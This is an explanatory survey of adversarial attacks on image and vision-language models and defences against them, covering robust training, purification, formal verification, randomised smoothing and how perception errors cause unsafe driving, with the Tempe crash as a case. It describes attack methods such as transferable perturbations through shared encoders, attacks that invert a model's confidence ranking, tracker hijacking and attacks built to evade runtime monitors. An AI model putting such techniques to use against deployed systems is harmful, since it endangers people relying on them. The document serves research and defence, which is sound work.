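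These results show that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images is not fixed, but they don't refute Tsipras and colleagues, whose argument concerns the trade-off that remains under the best possible training. That trade-off may be small on CIFAR-10, where the leading robust model is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's ordinary network, although the robust model learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the ordinary network did not have. The loss of accuracy is still large on datasets with 100 classes or full-size photographs, and nobody has shown how much of it better training could recover.

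### Models that share an image encoder

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about a picture. Its image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that the language part processes. Developers seldom train an encoder from scratch, and many reuse the public one from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. An attacker can compute a perturbation on that encoder and use it against models built on it without having run them.

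The same sharing lets a developer harden many models at once. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites several ways of doing so. Mao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP so that an attacked picture still matches the text that describes its class. Robust CLIP needs no labels. It trains a new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked picture nearly the same numbers as the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean one:

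$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The new encoder's outputs for clean images stay close to those of the original, so a developer can swap it into an existing model without changing the language part. Any loss of accuracy on clean images then affects every system that uses the encoder.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested how well perturbations carry over between models that take a picture as input and return a choice instead of free text. They optimised perturbations of size 8/255 on 160 pictures against three such models together, then tested the altered pictures on four others. The attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 72% to 83% of cases on the first three models, but in only 7%, 11%, 20% and 40% on the other four. It caused no such errors on geometry problems in those four.

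Lan and colleagues then counted only the pictures for which other AI models still gave the correct answer. The rates fell to 56–65% on the three models and 6–32% on the four. Some of the discarded pictures may have lost the evidence for the answer, like the invalid images in CIFAR-10. For others, the perturbation may have caused the checking models to err too, so the lower rates could be underestimates.

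An attack can do harm without changing a model's answer, because many systems accept an answer if the model's confidence is high and otherwise pass the question to a person. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered pictures by at most 8/255, required every word of the answer to stay the same, and checked the answers again after saving the pictures as 8-bit images. On four vision-language models, confidence fell for correct answers and rose for wrong ones, until nearly all the confidence measures they tried ranked wrong answers above right ones. The most damaging version of the attack requires the model's weights and knowledge of which answers are correct. A version that didn't use the correct answers did less damage but still reversed the ranking for the two measures they tried it on.

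Adversarial training did not fix the confidence measures. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained small networks to estimate confidence from the model's internal values, but those that resisted the attack did so by losing the information that made them useful. A separate model that checked the answers worked only while the attacker could neither query it nor obtain its gradients.

### Cleaning the picture first

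Purification cleans the picture before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. Most versions use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the incoming picture, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to the classifier.

Noise alone does not erase the perturbation. Suppose an attacker has moved all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 steps. The noise hides the change in any single value. But when the values are added up with signs that match the attacker's pattern, the change contributes 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 steps, about 11 times the noise's typical contribution of 40 × √3,072 ≈ 2,200. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model redrawing the picture without the pattern, and an attacker can look for a pattern that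 the diffusion model keeps.

That search is difficult because the gradient has to pass back through every stage of noise removal, which takes a great deal of memory, and because the noise differs on every run. Early tests took shortcuts and produced high scores. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* lists 71.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, and 70.5% for a 2023 variant by Lee and Kim. Both would rank near the top of the leaderboard if it admitted randomised defences. But these figures are only upper bounds, and Kassis and colleagues later broke defences of this kind.

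Purification also moves computation from training to use. The diffusion model has to run many times for each picture, and a camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame for all of these runs.

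## Proving that no small change alters the output

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes a network's output on a particular input, so no future attack within that size can succeed on that input. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy, while attacks give only an upper bound.

### Trying every input

Digital inputs are whole numbers, so there are finitely many of them, and a program could in principle run the network on every one within the budget. This is infeasible for photographs. Changing each value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by at most one step gives $3^{150{,}528}$ versions, about $10^{71{,}820}$. Chen and colleagues could list every rounded version of a handwritten digit only because so few of its pixels could cross a threshold.

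Enumeration does work for networks with few inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, applied it to networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. These networks replace a very large table of scores for five pieces of advice, such as "strong left". Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Jia and Rinard added a layer at the front that rounds each input to the nearest value in the table. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, the network can receive only

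$$32\times 41\times 41\times 4\times 4=860{,}672$$

different inputs. A single processor core ran the smaller of their two networks on all of them in 0.38 seconds and the larger one in 0.87 seconds. One safety rule concerns only 60 of these inputs, and checking it took 0.002 seconds for either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal arithmetic, needed 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one.

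Each measured angle is rounded to one of 41 values spaced 9° apart, so a tiny change that crosses a rounding threshold changes the network's input by 9°. Jia and Rinard consider this coarse rounding acceptable because earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues showed that rounding to the nearest table entry still gives effective advice.

The larger network processed about a million inputs per second. At that rate, trying every combination of one-step changes to 20 values would take about an hour. Doing the same for the 30 values in ten colour pixels would take about six and a half years.

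### Following a whole range at once

Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can reach. If each input $x_i$ of a weighted sum can move by at most $r_i$, the sum can move by at most $\sum_i |w_i|\,r_i$. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero, and the calculation continues with the next layer.

Take an invented network with two pixel values, which may change by $u_1$ and $u_2$, each between −1 and +1 step. Write $t=u_1+u_2$. The network has two neurons and answers "dog" if the score $s$ is above zero:

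$$h_1=\max(0,\,t),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,t-1),\qquad s=h_1-h_2+0.3$$

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | −2 | 2 |
| First neuron, $h_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| Second neuron, $h_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Score by interval bounds | 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7 | 2 − 0 + 0.3 = 2.3 |
| True score | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails, even though no allowed change alters the answer. The bound combines $h_1=0$ with $h_2=1$, which cannot occur together. $h_2$ reaches 1 only when $t=2$, and $h_1$ is then 2. Interval bounds do not account for both neurons depending on the same pixels, and in a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

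Linear bounds keep track of the shared dependence. They enclose each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For $t$ between −2 and 2,

$$h_1\ge\frac{t}{4},\qquad h_2\le\frac{t+2}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\ge\frac{t}{4}-\frac{t+2}{4}+0.3=-0.2$$

This is better than −0.7 but still not a proof. The slope of 1/4 in the first line is a choice, since any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for $h_1$. A slope of 0 would give −0.7 again. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind, and its extension α-CROWN uses gradients to search for the best slopes.

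Branch-and-bound finishes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. Here it can split on whether the first neuron is off or on:

- If $t\le 0$, both neurons give 0, and the score is exactly 0.3.
- If $0\le t\le 2$, then $h_1=t$ and $h_2\le t/2$, so the score is at least $t/2+0.3$, which is never below 0.3.

The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is always "dog". Each further split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided neurons could require up to $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion. Tight bounds settle many cases without further splitting.

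### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of these programs have competed every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of the July 2026 round. Its main track had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 problems in total. A tool earned points for each proof or valid counterexample within the time limit and lost 15 times as many for a wrong answer. These were the leading tools:

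| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Two developers created the newcomer, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

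The winner solved 94% of the problems, but that figure is a poor guide to performance on camera images. Nearly a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs. On CIFAR-100 photographs, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 cases, found counterexamples for 33 and left 40 undecided. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set and removed the images that the basic CROWN method could certify, so a random sample would have been easier. Only one network in the main track takes full-size ImageNet photographs, and it accounts for 18 problems.

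Verifiers can also contain bugs. To catch tools that wrongly report a proof, one set of problems includes counterexamples that projected gradient descent is unlikely to find. On this set, NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers want every tool to eventually output its proof so that a separate program can check it. Such proofs can be very long. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shortened them by 37% to 82%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

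### Training for certificates

A developer can make a network easier to certify by training it on bounds. Adversarial training raises the loss with an attack, which may miss the worst perturbation. Certified training instead calculates the loss from the lowest score that the correct class could have and the highest scores that the other classes could have, according to interval bounds. The network then learns weights for which these bounds are tight. But the bounds overstate the danger, as they did in the two-neuron example, so this training also penalises useful weights that do no harm. A recent method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes the two losses:

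$$\alpha\,L_{\text{bounds}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six networks this way for the competition and describes them as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network gets right and for which the verifier completes a proof:

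| Images and L-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

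TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The changes in its rows are the closest in size to the smallest change that an image file can record, but even for changes this small, the networks have a certificate for little more than a quarter of the images.

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is less than half of the 73.7% that the leading adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack. The verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided, so slow verification does not explain the gap. It also follows that the standard network classifies about a fifth of all test images correctly even though they have a real adversarial example. Training for tight bounds has therefore made proofs possible but produced a less accurate and less robust network. The leading network may well be more robust on most images, but it is much larger and was not trained for tight bounds, so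 a verifier could probably decide few of them.

At 2/255 the time limit matters more. The wide network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though fewer of its images have certificates.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it also works on large networks. It turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which adds bell-curve noise to many copies of the picture, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

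$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how large an L2 change $g$ can withstand. Suppose $f$ answers "dog" on at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies cross into regions where $f$ gives another answer. For a given $p$, the share of "dog" answers falls most when a flat border at right angles to $\delta$ separates "dog" from everything else. Even then the share is still

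$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. "Dog" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to an ordinary classifier's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, it gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because a flat border is the worst case.

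With $\sigma=0.5$, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and $p$ = 99%, the radius is $0.5\times 2.33\approx 1.16$. A one-step change to every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph has an L2 length of 1.52, so the certificate does not cover it. It does cover one-step changes to any 88,000 of the 150,528 values. It also covers any change to a single value, because such a change has a length of at most 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has far fewer values, so the same radius covers changes of up to five steps to every value.

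To cover a one-step change in every value of the larger photograph, $p$, the share of noisy copies that get the same answer, would have to be about 99.88%. The true share is unknown, so a program estimates it from a sample and uses a lower bound that has, say, a 0.1% chance of being too high. The certificate then has the same chance of being wrong. If every sampled copy gets the same answer, 688 copies are enough to support a bound of 99%, but 99.88% takes about 5,900. At 30 frames a second, the model would have to process all these copies within 33 milliseconds.

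More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$ but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 127.5 steps, half the brightness range. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, a radius that covers one-step changes to about a ninth of the values in a photograph.

### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof's

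Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders.

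Attackers can exploit differences between the idealised network that a verifier checks and the version that runs. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe an earlier 2020 paper in which Jia and Rinard made adversarial examples for the running version of a network after a verifier had proved that its idealised version had none.

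Such an attack can succeed only if the rounding errors exceed the margin in the proof. In the two-neuron example the margin is 0.3, which is far larger than the rounding error in a sum of such small numbers. A picture with a proved margin of one ten-millionth is much less safe. A network whose weights differ greatly in size can also have large rounding errors, as in the sum with 100,000,000 and 1.

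In 2025 the competition organisers found that some counterexamples broke a rule on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth, and two of the seven tools swapped places. In 2026 the organisers settled on one software version to decide whether a counterexample is valid. The change to the input must stay within the allowed limit, with no tolerance. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible, but that they still depend on the software.

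Enumeration avoids the gap if it runs on the real device, because it then tests the arithmetic that the aircraft or car will use. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT on an ordinary processor, include the rounding errors in their bounds. Another approach is to verify the program code that implements the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems and compares eight software verifiers on them. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the CIFAR-100 networks in the competition.

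### Exact proofs for low-precision networks

Networks that compute in whole numbers avoid this problem with the order of addition, because whole-number sums are exact unless they overflow. But their rounding is much coarser, so a proof for the original network does not carry over to its 8-bit copy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, show this on a small network that stores every number in sixteenths. The input (0.616, 0.114) becomes 10 and 2 sixteenths. The original network gives the two classes scores of 0.499 and 0.640, while the rounded one gives 8 and 10 sixteenths, or 0.500 and 0.625. The second class still wins, but its lead shrinks from 0.141 to 0.125. If the lead had been 0.01, rounding could have changed the answer. Rounding can also either create or remove an adversarial example.

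For ReLU networks that compute with real numbers, deciding whether a counterexample exists, meaning a small change that alters the output, is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every such problem, but a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard for low-precision networks. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that some of these are much harder than any problem in NP.

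The theorem is less discouraging for an 8-bit network than it seems, because its proof uses neurons whose numbers have exponentially many bits. When every number has 8 bits, running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, so the problem is in NP. Verification is still difficult in practice because rounding turns each neuron's response into a staircase with up to 256 flat steps. Without rounding, a ReLU has two straight pieces, so a verifier needs at most two cases for it.

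Integer programming handles the staircase without listing its steps. If a neuron rounds the sum $a$ to the whole number $y$, then

$$a-\tfrac12\;\le\;y\;\le\;a+\tfrac12$$

and a few yes-or-no variables describe what happens when the result reaches the lowest or highest value that the neuron can store. A standard solver then looks for whole-number pixel values within the budget that give a wrong answer, or proves that there are none. Its counterexamples are therefore real digital images, unlike the ones that Bu and colleagues saw disappear when they rounded a verifier's output.

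QVIP was about a hundred times faster than the verifier by Henzinger and colleagues, which had been up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools. QVIP handled changes of up to 30 steps per pixel, but the networks had only 858 to 894 neurons, 784 of which were the pixels of a small greyscale picture. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that networks with different numbers of bits had similar accuracy but very different provable robustness. More bits made the networks more robust when the training had allowed for the rounding.

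Smoothing can also run entirely in whole numbers. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues draw the noise from a bell curve defined only at whole-number steps, where each value $k$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}$. They prove an L2 guarantee for this noise, whereas the errors from rounding ordinary bell-curve noise are hard to include in the proof. On ordinary processors and phones, their method ran four to five times faster than smoothing with 32-bit numbers and had similar accuracy. It still has to run the network many times for each picture.

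### One input, one norm, one size

A certificate applies to one input and to one kind of change, up to a fixed size. A certificate for changes of up to two steps per value does not cover a three-step change to a single pixel. A certified L2 radius of 1.16 on a large photograph covers big changes to a few values, but not a one-step change to every value.

Verification also proves only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, a verifier may be able to prove that it will keep doing so under every small change. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking answers against the labels of the test images, but a car on the road meets scenes that nobody has labelled. A program could try to certify each new frame and treat a failure as a warning, but many of the warnings would be false alarms. On the CIFAR-10 network with the highest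 certified accuracy, more than a fifth of the correct answers had no certificate.

The aircraft networks allow broader guarantees because their inputs are quantities that engineers can interpret, such as distance and angle. An engineer can write a rule for every aircraft within a given range of these values, and a verifier can check the whole range. Nobody can write down the pixel values of every possible picture of a pedestrian, so verifiers of image networks start from particular pictures.

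Realistic changes are harder to describe than a limit on how much each pixel may change, but some of the competition's problems are meant to represent them. In one set, a camera moves or turns slightly in a room. The developers worked out each pixel's lowest and highest value during the movement, and the verifier has to cover every combination of values within these ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples for 6, although some of the counterexamples may combine pixel values that no single camera position would produce. The movements are extremely small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025°.

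Another set of cases uses a generator network that slants handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other 8, but the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generator can draw. For object detection, the competition uses a much smaller version of the well-known detector YOLO, on pictures of 52 × 52 pixels. A proof must show that the detector still places at least one box on the original object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this rule and still report a nonexistent vehicle elsewhere in the picture.

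## From a perception error to an unsafe action

A certificate covers one output of one network, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses that output.

### One missed pedestrian

A car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop under hard braking. If a pedestrian is standing in its lane 40 metres ahead, the software must start braking within the next 25 metres. A camera recording 20 frames a second captures about 37 frames over that distance.

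If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the next program, the tracker, can still estimate where the pedestrian is, because it links boxes from frame to frame and predicts where each object should be next. Trackers also filter out brief false detections. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, which start a track after four detections in a row and end it after six misses in a row.

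Under these rules, the tracker can tolerate many missed detections, but it fails abruptly once misses become frequent enough. If the detector misses the pedestrian in half of all frames, at random, the tracker still has a track about 81% of the time. If it misses nine frames in ten, the tracker has a track less than 0.1% of the time, because four detections in a row hardly ever occur. Real misses also come in runs, since neighbouring frames look alike, so six in a row are more likely than in this calculation, which treats misses as independent.

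Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of lidar and radar. If the software accepts a detection from any one sensor, lidar or radar can make up for the camera missing a pedestrian, but the car also brakes for every sensor's false alarms. If the software requires two sensors to agree, a miss by one of them can leave the pedestrian undetected.

The planner predicts where each object will go and chooses a path and speed. It can compensate for a wrong label by slowing down for anything unidentified near the lane. If the label determines the prediction, however, the error affects the plan. For example, the planner will expect a pedestrian labelled as a parked car to stay still. Braking is the last stage, and spare braking power can make up for a late decision, but at 48 km/h the car travels 13 metres during each second of delay.

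### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed what the software had computed. Nobody had tampered with the sensors, and they detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, and shows how hard the car would have had to brake from that moment to stop in time:

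| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | 3 to 4 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4 |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 7 |
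| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.5 |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. A tracker should smooth out such label changes, but here they led to a wrong prediction.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. Avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s², and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The last safeguard was the human operator, who had been looking down for most of the final six seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep an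 object's history when its label changes, and to brake at its limit even when it cannot prevent the crash.

### Counting collisions instead of missed boxes

In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the vehicle, which changes what the sensors record next. Wang and colleagues used one to find out whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car fail to stop. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then used these detection rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes.

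The attacks hid the sign from the detector about 45% of the time on average, but the car stopped correctly in every run at 25 to 35 mph. The attacks worked best from far away, where the car does not yet need to detect the sign. One detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the point where a car at 30 mph has to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to target the distances that matter for braking. For one detector, the missed-detection rate over all distances rose only from 41% to 62%, but the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign rose from 0% to 80% at 30 mph and to 100% at 35 mph. A detection score is therefore a poor measure of danger, which it can overstate or understate.

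People were less well protected than signs. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt led to a simulated collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. The existing pattern caused collisions in 0% to 20% of runs at 25 mph, depending on the detector, but in 60% to 100% at 35 mph. Each figure is based on ten runs. The simulation also dropped detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses over many consecutive frames would delete more tracks.

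Those patterns are large and visible. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested changes of at most four or eight steps per pixel value, which added ghost objects to the camera pictures. The attacker computed them without access to the driving software. Two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a 1.1-kilometre route through simulated traffic. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle hit and 0.7 for each red light run:

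| Largest change | Attacked frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100 | 74 |
| 4 steps | all | 23 | 70 |
| 4 steps | every 4th | 1 | 70 |
| 4 steps | every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| 8 steps | all | 5 | 50 |
| 8 steps | every 4th | 22 | 35 |
| 8 steps | every 11th | 60 | 42 |

Altering about two frames a second was enough to lower Transfuser's score to 60, the score that results from one collision with another vehicle. Interfuser's score fell only from 74 to 70, but its behaviour changed. Without an attack, it broke no rules but ran out of time because it kept stopping unnecessarily. Under attack, it finished the route but ran a red light.

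These scores cannot be read as accident rates. The tests used one route and apparently one run per setting, and stronger or more frequent attacks often did less harm. Under simulated electromagnetic interference, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings, which was higher than its score with no attack.

Simulation may also miss failures. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) describe tests of a small camera-guided rover in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They added noise to a few round spots covering less than a tenth of the picture, and counted a failure only when the rover left its track. They then tried 60 of these perturbations on the physical rover, 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. Nearly all the perturbations that caused a failure in simulation also caused one on the physical rover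 (a precision of 0.95). But a third of the perturbations that drove the physical rover off its track had caused no failure in simulation.

### Several frames

The longer a tracker keeps an object after its last detection, the harder the tracker is to defeat with missed detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that keeps an object for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. An attacker who only hides the object has to succeed in 60 frames in a row, and the paper notes that no earlier attack had come close to the 98.3% success rate this implies.

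The same paper describes an attack that gets around the tracker's memory. The attacker shifts the detected box slightly, so the tracker estimates a false speed and moves the track away from the real object. This succeeded every time with as few as three altered frames. The tracker's long memory then preserves the false track. The multi-sweep lidar detectors in *ATLAS* showed a similar trade-off between missed and phantom vehicles.

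### Several sensors

In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, the attack affected only the cameras. Transfuser also uses lidar, but its score still fell sharply even though the lidar data remained correct. A network that merges its sensor data internally learns how much weight to give each sensor from training data in which the sensors normally agree, so it won't necessarily rely on the lidar when the camera data is wrong.

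Using a separate detector for each sensor and combining their outputs with a simple rule avoids this weakness. It also makes testing easier, because an engineer can measure each detector's failures separately. The sensors still have to fail for different reasons. A stereo pair doesn't meet this condition, because both cameras record the same misleading pattern, as in the 2026 braking test.

### Comparing the outputs of two tasks

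A runtime monitor checks the perception software while it is in use. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the boxes from an object detector with the outlines from a segmentation model. Two findings match if they overlap enough and have the same label. With $m$ matches among $a$ boxes and $b$ outlines, their consistency score works out as

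$$C=\frac{2m}{a+b}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. In one pair of models it averaged 0.91 on clean street scenes, and 0.10 after an attack of up to 16 steps on the detector.

The best pairs reached an AUC of 0.999, so a randomly chosen clean picture almost always scored higher than a randomly chosen attacked one. Surprisingly, these were pairs of similar networks. An attack on one network also caused errors in the other, but the errors differed, so their outputs disagreed. Chen and colleagues also built an attack that fools both models and pushes their outputs towards agreement. It raised the score of attacked pictures to 0.52, but the AUC was still 0.95. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect.

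Because the score covers the whole picture, it can stay high when one object is missing. If the segmentation model outlines 20 objects and the detector finds all of them except one pedestrian, the score is 38/39, or 0.97, which is higher than the average for clean pictures. The attacks in the main tests scattered errors across the scene, but an attacker who removes a single person might go unnoticed. One missing object lowers the score more in an emptier scene, and Chen and colleagues report that the monitor did catch a printed patch that hid a traffic sign. If both models miss the pedestrian, the monitor cannot detect the error because their outputs agree.

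Sahu and colleagues built a different monitor, which compares three overlapping camera views across two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. However, it was trained and tested on the same three kinds of attack, and the attackers did not know about it.

An alarm must also trigger a response, such as slowing the car down or pulling over. But a monitor that triggers such a response every few minutes creates a new danger, and engineers who distrust their alarms may delay the response, as Uber's did by one second.

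### Failures with a common cause

The case for extra sensors and monitors usually rests on multiplying their failure probabilities. If a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in one situation in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss in one situation in a million.

Now suppose that all the misses happen in rain at night, which makes up 1% of situations. In those situations each sensor misses one pedestrian in ten. Each still fails once in 1,000 overall. But both fail in

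$$0.01\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.0001$$

of situations, or one in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the multiplication promised. A third sensor with the same weakness brings this to one in 100,000 instead of the expected one in a billion.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) give the general rule in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* If each system fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, both fail with probability

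$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

The correlation is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the two always fail together. In the rain example it is about 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the joint failure rate from one in a million to one in 91,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 in the errors of paired small networks that classified handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. At a correlation of 0.6, two systems that each fail once in 1,000 would fail together about once in 1,700, so the second adds very little protection. Using different network designs hardly lowered the correlation. Training on separate images lowered it somewhat, and giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional object helped more, though not enough to justify multiplying the two failure rates as if the failures were independent. These were toy networks with high error rates,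 and a camera and a lidar may well share fewer failures. But that would have to be measured, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly.

Cars that run the same software also fail in the same ways. In December 2023 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same truck. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the truck's motion because of this unusual position.

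An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing the common cause of failure. The risk then depends on how often both sensors fail under the conditions the attacker has arranged, not on the average over all weather and roads.

### What kilometres and flight hours can show

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

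$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So $n$ trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

Germany had four road deaths per billion kilometres driven in 2019, or one per 250 million. Showing that automated cars do no worse would therefore take 750 million kilometres without a death. Gottschalk and colleagues require cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, allow perception errors to account for at most half of the remaining risk, and count one camera frame for every ten metres. In their most favourable case, testing would then take 1.5 trillion labelled frames, at a cost of more than a trillion euros. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million frames, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

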